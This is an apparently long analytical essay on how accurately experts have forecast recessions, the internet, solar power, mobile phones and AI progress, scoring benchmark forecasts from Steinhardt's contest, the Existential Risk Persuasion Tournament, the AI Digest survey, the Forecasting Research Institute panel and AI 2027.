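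The economist David Andolfatto objected to the idea that economists should be able to forecast turning points in the economy at all, comparing it to divination in a reply to Potter's article that the blogger himaginary (2011) quotes in *大不況はなぜ予測できなかったか*. Potter agreed that timing is difficult but pointed out that very few economists at government agencies and large banks had predicted how deep a recession would be if one came. Because crises are rare, economists can be excused for not predicting the year of one, but less so for expecting any recession to be mild.

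Regulators could also have acted without a confident forecast. Potter admits that the New York Fed played down a fall in house prices because its staff found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, and says the standard of evidence should have been much lower. In 2009 American regulators tested whether large banks had enough capital to survive a recession worse than most forecasters expected. A similar test in 2006 would have been useful even if the chance of a crisis had been only 5%.

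Economists sometimes expect too much change. In October 2022, after the Fed had raised interest rates rapidly to reduce inflation, economists polled by The Wall Street Journal put the average chance of a recession within a year at 63%, but no recession came. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Make Upward Revisions to Near-Term Growth and Job Gains* (2023) reports that its panel raised its growth forecast for the third quarter of 2023 from 0.6% to 1.9%. The first official estimate for that quarter was 4.9%. The recession forecasts were wrong even though they followed a reasonable base rate, since sharp rises in interest rates had often come before recessions.

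## How experts forecast the internet and other new technologies

Economists can work out a base rate for recessions from many past ones, but a new technology has no such record, so forecasters have to decide which older technologies it resembles. They also tend to treat several questions as one: whether the technology will work, how quickly people will adopt it, and how much it will change the economy. The answers can be very different. AT&T had a working video telephone in 1964, for example, but found few customers for it.

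### Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman

In February 1995 Newsweek published "The Internet? Bah!" by Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades. Stoll wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" (the full article appears in The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*). Nicholas Negroponte, director of the MIT Media Lab, had predicted that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, and Stoll replied, "Uh, sure." Many of his objections were to the equipment of the day. He complained that reading a book on a disc was unpleasant and that nobody could take a laptop to the beach.

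About 14% of American adults used the internet that year, according to the Pew Research Center. About half did by 2000 and two-thirds by 2005. Stoll later called the article his "1995 howler", in a comment quoted by Houston Press. But he had also complained that the internet lacked editors and reviewers, so readers did not know what to ignore. Houston Press credits him with noticing this serious problem early.

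In December 1995, Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, wrongly predicted in the magazine InfoWorld that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", according to a database of predictions at Elon University. One of his 11 reasons was that the network handled overloads poorly and that flat-rate pricing could not pay for more capacity.

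Metcalfe judged his forecast of a catastrophic internet collapse by whether there had been a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. In the largest outage of 1996, at the internet provider AOL, users lost 118 million hours. *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997) describes how he ate the column with a spoon in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference. He apologised for being wrong about the gigalapse but added, "I stand by my story", because the internet had slowed down and had some large outages. He later told a reporter that he had been almost right, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse*. By then he described his prediction as one of slowdowns and occasional breakdowns, a much weaker claim than the original. Normalcy bias can't explain his failed forecast, because he predicted a disruption and life went on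 as usual.

The economist Paul Krugman made the best-known of the three forecasts in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998). He predicted in June 1998 that the internet's growth would slow drastically and that by 2005 or so its effect on the economy would prove "no greater than the fax machine's". He based this on a flaw he saw in "Metcalfe's law", which holds that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of its size. Ten users can form 45 pairs and 100 users 4,950, but Krugman thought most of those connections were worthless because "most people have nothing to say to each other". Even if he was right, a network can be very valuable to people who use only a few of its connections.

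Krugman took the outside view. He looked back at *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. By his count, only about a third had happened, so he concluded that technology usually disappoints. But he also noted that most of the successes were in information processing. The internet belonged to that field, where the book's forecasts had been much more accurate.

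In 2013 Krugman said the line about the fax machine came from a playful article for The New York Times Magazine, written as if in 2098. Snopes found that the magazine had published that article in 1996 and that the line was not in it. Krugman then said he must have written the 1998 piece quickly, had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong". Econlib (2014) quotes him admitting that he had also been wrong to doubt that a productivity boom was coming.

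### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Much of the telecommunications industry was making the opposite mistake. In April 1998 a US Commerce Department report repeated an estimate that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year (2^3.65 ≈ 12.6). In a message headed *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) traces the estimate through a company white paper to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, a large internet provider. In a later message, he explains that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic across the whole internet.

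The claim had been roughly true for a short time. Traffic on the main American networks grew about 100-fold in 1995 and 1996, then went back to doubling about once a year. In *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) pointed out that the Commerce Department's source used no data from after 1996. So when Krugman predicted in 1998 that growth would slow drastically, it already had, though traffic was still doubling every year.

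Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, used simple arithmetic to test a similar claim, that traffic was doubling every three months. At the end of 1994 the main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months for six years would multiply that by about 17 million (2²⁴). Split among 500 million users, that would be about 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night. Most people at the time had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Actual traffic at the end of 2000 was about 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the claim implied.

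Exponential growth bias may have helped this forecast survive even though it was far too high, whereas people usually cite the bias to explain forecasts that are too low. Someone who does not realise how large a quantity becomes after 24 doublings won't notice that the claim is impossible. Investors and officials had also seen a real regime shift in 1995, and they kept believing it was under way after it had ended.

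Odlyzko's *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010) reports what network engineers told him. By the late 1990s, engineers with long experience at large providers were sure that the claim of tenfold yearly growth in internet traffic was false, but they did not say so in public. Some did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and the claim was useful to anyone asking for a bigger budget. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko met AT&T managers who had been repeating the claim to customers, and he persuaded them that traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was gaining market share rather than losing it, yet many of the people at the meeting seemed disappointed.

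Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001) says that the telecommunications crash of 2000 came when investors realised that capacity greatly exceeded demand. The industry lost $2 trillion in stock value and more than 480,000 jobs in 18 months, according to an opening statement in *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2006), the record of a July 2002 Senate Commerce Committee hearing. The traffic claim was only one cause, as senators also blamed accounting fraud and there had been a recession.

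Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 even though it had correctly forecast that demand would double each year. It had assumed that competitors would struggle to lay their own cables, but many succeeded, encouraged by the belief that demand was growing much faster.

### How often technology forecasts come true

Famous mistakes are poor evidence of how accurate forecasters usually are, because people remember and repeat the most embarrassing ones. Elon University's database partly corrects for this by collecting more than 4,000 predictions about the internet from 1990 to 1995, with their original wording and dates. But the predictions aren't a random sample, so they can't reliably show how often forecasters were right.

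Other researchers have scored whole sets of forecasts. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of 100 innovations. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared forecasts made by different methods. They checked 310 forecasts in their first project and 1,055 after extending it, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior scientists working for the US Army to judge forecasts from the 1990s, including some from a novel.

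Two other studies also looked for important technologies that forecasters had missed. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, checked what experts had said in 2001 about breakthroughs in Alzheimer's and heart disease. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked at 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's Technology Review magazine named between 2001 and 2005, and excluded seven as too vague to assess.

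| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | About 45% judged accurate |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated forecasts from many sources | Up to 10 | 38–39% successful |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated forecasts from many sources | 11 or more | 14% successful |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | Average accuracy of 76% |
| Shekelle and Goldman | 17 medical predictions | Up to 20 | 15 close or directionally correct |
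| Funk | 33 "breakthroughs" | 10–14 | 4 had markets above $10 billion |

Much of the variation comes from how the researchers defined success. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. An event predicted in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, and gave partial credit. A working system anywhere in the world was enough, even if no army had adopted it. Funk required commercial success, which is much harder to achieve.

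Judgments of the magazine's choices can also change with time. Funk placed natural language processing, a choice for 2001, among technologies with annual sales of $1 billion to $5 billion. Companies that sell large language models now earn far more than that, so the choice looks much better after 25 years than it did after 15.

Hit rates also depend on how bold the predictions are. Cold Takes scored long-range predictions by three science fiction writers and found that Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke each got about half right, similar to Kahn and Wiener, while Robert Heinlein got about 35%. These numbers alone don't show who was the best forecaster, because they don't account for how likely each prediction seemed at the time.

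Calibration is easier to judge when forecasters state their confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that their innovations were very likely. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean that they expected about that share of the innovations to happen, which would make them hugely overconfident, though he admits that the wording is ambiguous. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concludes that most old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to learn much from.

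### Whether forecasters expect too little change

Checking which predicted innovations failed to appear can show where forecasters were too optimistic. Finding out where they were too pessimistic also requires counting the important technologies they left out. Krugman could not think of any missing from Kahn and Wiener's list. Shekelle and Goldman found three medical breakthroughs that had not been predicted. Technology Review's editors expected too much of some technologies and overlooked others that became far larger. Funk found eight that they had missed with sales above $10 billion by 2015, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion.

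The most direct evidence on timing comes from Fye and colleagues, who found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take as to underestimate it. If normalcy bias strongly affected technology forecasts in general, overestimates should have been more common. However, a comparison of dates can't easily include events that never happen, so it may miss some of the most overoptimistic forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

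These averages may hide differences between fields. In Albright's study, about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found a smaller gap, with 87% accuracy for military technologies that collect or process information and 65% for those with physical effects. Albright suggests that computing forecasts did well because capabilities were already rising and costs falling steadily in 1967. The economist John Kay argues that anyone who had extrapolated the pace of change in the mid-1960s would have overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. A sceptic who judges computing by the record of technology as a whole is therefore likely to underestimate its progress.

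Expertise seems to help with some questions more than others. Wise found that experts in a field predicted it no better than other people did. Fye and colleagues found that experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, but that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, predicted the timing better. An expert may understand why a technology is possible without knowing how long companies will take to pay for it and make it reliable.

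### Solar panels and mobile phones

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2009 its annual outlook projected 244 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2030, but the world passed that figure in 2016. Later editions often projected that annual installations would stay near the level at the time, but installations kept rising.

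Extrapolating past growth in solar capacity was much more accurate than the IEA's projection for the first several years, but would have become absurd later. The world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2009, after roughly a decade of growth at nearly 40% a year. The IEA's projection for 2030 implied average growth of only about 12% a year. Growth of 40% a year would have led to about 240 gigawatts in 2016, when the actual total was about 300. But the same rate continued to 2030 would give about 27,000 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of all the world's power stations today.

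The IEA defends its figures by saying that it publishes scenarios, not forecasts. The 2009 figure assumed that governments would not introduce new policies, and subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere later helped make solar panels cheaper. This is a fair defence of one edition but a weaker defence of the series, because the agency could see that policies kept changing and costs kept falling. Repeatedly assuming that installations would level off looks like status quo reasoning, though the errors are not independent because one trend drove them all. Energy forecasters also do not always underestimate new technologies, since many expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture.

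An even more famous underestimate is poorly documented. In the early 1980s, the story goes, AT&T asked the consulting firm McKinsey how many mobile phones would be in use by 2000. McKinsey is said to have answered 900,000, citing heavy handsets, short battery life, patchy coverage and expensive calls. People usually trace the story to a 1999 article in The Economist, published well over a decade after the supposed study, and McKinsey's report has never been made public.

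Accounts also disagree about whether the forecast covered the whole world, as The Economist described it, or only the United States, as in many later versions. There were about 740 million mobile subscribers worldwide in 2000 and about 109 million in the United States, so the forecast was too low by a factor of either 820 or 120. The story is best treated as an anecdote until someone produces the original report. If it is accurate, McKinsey made the same mistake as Stoll, judging future demand by the faults of the first products.

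### From a working technology to a changed economy

People do not always want a technology that works. Kahn and Wiener predicted automated grocery and department stores. Kay notes that these are technically feasible but that shoppers do not want them. Even popular products take time to spread. Odlyzko observed in the early 2000s that, apart from the web and browsers, new products and services on the internet still took about a decade to reach most of society, much as new products had before the internet.

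Wise found that predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. To predict an economic effect, a forecaster must be right about whether the technology works, how many people use it, and how businesses reorganise around it. If a forecaster has a 70% chance of being right at each of these stages, provided the earlier ones were right, the chance of getting all three right is only 34% (0.7³).

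Krugman's forecast shows how hard it is to measure a technology's effects, even afterwards. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* calls his prediction about the internet's growth completely wrong but defends part of what he said about the economy. American labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice as fast as in the previous two decades, so he was wrong to dismiss the boom. But growth then fell back to about its old rate, just as most Americans were getting online.

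Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, who wrote *Freakonomics*, answered Krugman in 2014 by pointing out that Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth more than $700 billion, more than the annual output of all but 18 countries. That comparison is misleading because a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while a country's output covers a single year. Market value also leaves out the value people get from free services such as search and email, and productivity figures largely miss it too. The internet clearly changed how people live far more than the fax machine did, but it is harder to say how much more it had added to measured output by 2005, and Krugman never said which measure he had in mind.

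## Forecasts of AI progress scored against results

Forecasts about AI benchmarks are easier to score than Krugman's prediction about the internet, because everyone agrees beforehand on what to measure and when. Researchers have collected such forecasts since 2021, and enough deadlines have passed to compare the accuracy of superforecasters, AI researchers, enthusiasts and the public.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

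In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from 60 to 70 people on the platform Hypermind. They predicted the highest score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, the general knowledge test described earlier. The third tested whether systems could recognise what was happening in videos, and the fourth tested whether they could recognise images altered to fool them.

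| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Only the score on altered images was lower than they expected. Steinhardt found that worrying because it suggested that AI systems' capabilities were improving faster than their reliability.

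The size of the MATH error depended on when one result was published. The best score was about 7% until 30 June 2022, when Minerva's developers reported that their model had scored 50.3%. If they had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The longer-range forecasts were too low either way. The same forecasters expected 52% in June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly optimistic, and Minerva nearly reached it three years early.

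Small prizes, about $20 per person for each question, may partly explain the forecasters' errors, as may Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a range they could enter. So Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

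Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse, but they had not recorded any forecasts. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were far beyond what AI could do.

Some forecasters learned quickly from the surprise. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored the forecasts for June 2023, including Steinhardt's own from July 2022. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result, although they answered a month after Steinhardt published his reasoning.

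Steinhardt had also listed the improvements he thought could raise the MATH score, and most of them happened. His main oversight was not anticipating that developers would also train larger models on more data, which raises scores.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger contest, with 169 participants, about threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts, but other accounts reverse the two figures. Participants made forecasts, discussed them over four stages and tried to persuade one another. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for reasoning that helped others.

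By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test with long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
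| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances each group gave to progress at least this fast, an unbiased group would average about 50% over many questions. By that standard, both groups were too pessimistic about the pace of progress, and the superforecasters much more so. But there were only four questions, and all depended on the same improvements in language models, so they are closer to one or two independent tests than to four.

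Some superforecasters may not have known how good AI already was. In the first stage, they put the 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to anticipate Minerva and may have run out of time to revise their answers. The experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva sooner. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. They still gave the eventual score less than a one in ten chance, which suggests that they knew about the recent progress but adjusted too little for it.

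Normalcy bias is a less natural explanation, because both groups also underestimated progress on a reading test, where a better score wouldn't disrupt anyone's life.

### Where the same forecasters expected too much

Participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

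The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on AI, hydrogen and carbon capture. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about the other two. Their advantage on AI therefore does not prove that they understood it better, since specialists may just expect more from technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

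However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and it slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

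Expecting little change worked badly on AI benchmarks but well in most of the tournament. A superforecaster who had relied on this habit for years had no obvious reason to drop it for four of the 38 questions unless they recognised in advance that language models were an exception.

The institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserved the most trust. It compared participants' short-term accuracy with the probabilities they gave to catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. This is only weak evidence that short-term accuracy is irrelevant to judging long-term forecasts, because the accuracy scores combined questions about AI, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and energy. Someone could be very good at forecasting AI and still have an ordinary overall score.

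The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### What enthusiasts expected for 2025

People who already believe that AI is advancing rapidly should be less likely to underestimate it. A survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, can be used to test this. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey received 421 responses between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents had studied or worked in AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

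Epoch AI scored the survey's forecasts in early 2026 with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members had helped write the survey.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, 1 = expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
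| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

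The forecasts for the five benchmarks were good. Two medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Respondents could also give an 80% range, and on average 81% of these ranges contained the result. The ranges were very well calibrated, far better than those of disease modellers in March 2020, but only about a third to two-fifths of those who answered each question gave a usable one.

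The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored far higher than any before it. The median answer was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

Respondents also worked from old figures. The survey gave the best score on Cybench as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the median respondent had started from 45% and expected the same 27-point increase, the forecast would have been 72%, which would have halved the error. Some respondents also expected companies not to publish high hacking scores, for fear of attracting scrutiny.

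The revenue forecast had a similar flaw, because the figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the three companies' true starting revenue at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have raised that to $22 billion. Outdated information therefore accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which even this unusually optimistic group did not expect.

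Respondents also underestimated one of the dangers. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which Epoch AI judged did happen. They were more confident that the ratings for hacking (60%) and for AI acting autonomously (65%) would increase, and both did. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about what they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

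But respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. They expected the share of the public naming technology as America's most important problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. The same respondents underestimated how much money AI companies would make, so they did not overestimate AI's social effects in general.

Those who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the gap could easily be due to chance. Cotra came third in this survey of forecasts for 2025, but her time-horizon forecast for 2026 soon looked too low.

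### How the expert panel changed its mind

Respondents to the AI Digest's survey chose to take part, and many had similar views of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute selected a broader group for its monthly panel. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, as well as superforecasters and the public.

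These groups of experts differed little. The institute compared their forecasts in pairs on every question where the answers clearly implied faster or slower progress, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people who work in the AI industry. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts.

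In mid-2025 the institute asked panellists to rate the impact that AI would have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, and it repeated the question in April and May 2026. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the average expected level for people who answered both times:

| Group | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
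|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI most in 2022, revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the two groups halved. On some questions, superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than the experts do. Their median year for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

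The averages also don't show that participants revised their answers in both directions. About 15% raised their answer by more than a level, and 11% lowered it by as much. They had seen the same nine months of news, so they must have disagreed about what it meant for 2040.

### A year's forecast nearly met in three weeks

The 2026 round also asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

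The experts' forecast implied a little under 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one doubling about every seven months. That is very close to the long-term trend, so exponential growth bias does not explain why the forecast was low. As a group, the experts continued the old trend and gave little weight to signs that progress had sped up.

Their longer forecast, however, implies a slowdown. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. If it grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would get there in about September 2027. Reaching eight hours no earlier than 2030 means a doubling time of at least 29 months. The superforecasters predicted 2028, which implies a milder slowdown, and the public predicted 2037.

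Exponential growth bias would produce this pattern, in which forecasts follow the trend for a few months and then fall further and further below it. But experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as shortages of money or electricity, and the two medians may come from different people.

### The disputed scenario question

In its first round, the panel considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the experts had been asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, and a forecast of that vote may differ from the scenario's probability.

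Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panellist will choose rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. Both might answer 23%, although only the second sees any chance of progress that dramatic. A third who agrees with the second might answer 0%, because that is the most likely vote. After critics pointed out this ambiguity, the institute corrected its description of the result.

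Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress. In it, AI could do about half of freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours, and robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents had no option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that they only had to choose the closest match, and that some thought AI had already passed the slow scenario. The answers therefore can't show how many experts expected AI to stall. Listing three fairly ambitious futures may also have encouraged respondents to expect more progress, though nobody has tested this.

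The wording still matters because the Forecasting Research Institute uses slow and rapid scenarios in later rounds. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covering May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next round, which closed on 7 July. The median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades.

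Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but something close to one of the events forecast in the May and June round has already happened. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

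Superforecasters' own views have caused a similar argument. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of when they expected AI to beat them at forecasting. It argues that "bullish" was the wrong word for their answers. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched them on its test.

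### Which group was closest

In October 2026, Todd scored the groups' forecasts against AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts as a panel member fell between those of the typical expert and the company leaders.

On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above every group's average forecast. AI systems reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected 4% of work to be AI-assisted by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

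Cautious forecasts did better on the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there were none. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may prove too high. A forecast that benchmarks would rise quickly while most of the economy changed little would have been very accurate.

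The verdict on company leaders is more generous than it first appears. Todd's rule is that what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. A delay to 18 months means progress ran at a third of the predicted pace, which is a large error, even if it is smaller than the errors of people who expected the same result in ten years.

Bold public predictions look much worse in one tally. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five such predictions, and only one had come true, a forecast that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The other four overestimated progress. For example, Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and an earlier forecast had said that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

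This unsigned website deliberately selects the loudest predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly optimistic. In both assessments, company leaders tend to name dates that are too early, but the assessments differ on how much that matters.

Company leaders also have inside information. One participant in the 2022 tournament later said they had skipped the MMLU question because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 and they already knew its score.

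A better comparison would put company leaders, superforecasters and researchers in the same tournament. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for each group. They caution that nobody yet knows how to extend these methods to questions about the more distant future.

### A forecast that was too fast

Some independent forecasters have also overestimated the speed of AI progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group graded its forecasts for 2025 by estimating the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If a development took 18 months instead of the 12 in the scenario, the pace would be 67%.

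The overall figure of about 65% depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, so that a subject with many predictions would not dominate. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%. In July 2026 they raised their main estimate to about 75% as more data arrived, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%.

The worst forecast was for SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted, while its revenue was slightly higher than forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in the group's intended forecast, or 66% of the pace in an erroneous graph it had published.

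Even so, *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts Todd examined. After a year at 75% of the predicted pace, progress is only three months behind the forecast. *AI 2027* also described the most likely course of events rather than a median. There is a limit to how fast progress can go, but delays can be very long, so the most likely date comes before the median. Its authors could therefore think 2027 was the most likely year and still expect to wait longer.

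In November 2026 the group concluded that the real world was ahead of the scenario on one important measure, how much AI was speeding up AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario did not reach until five months later.

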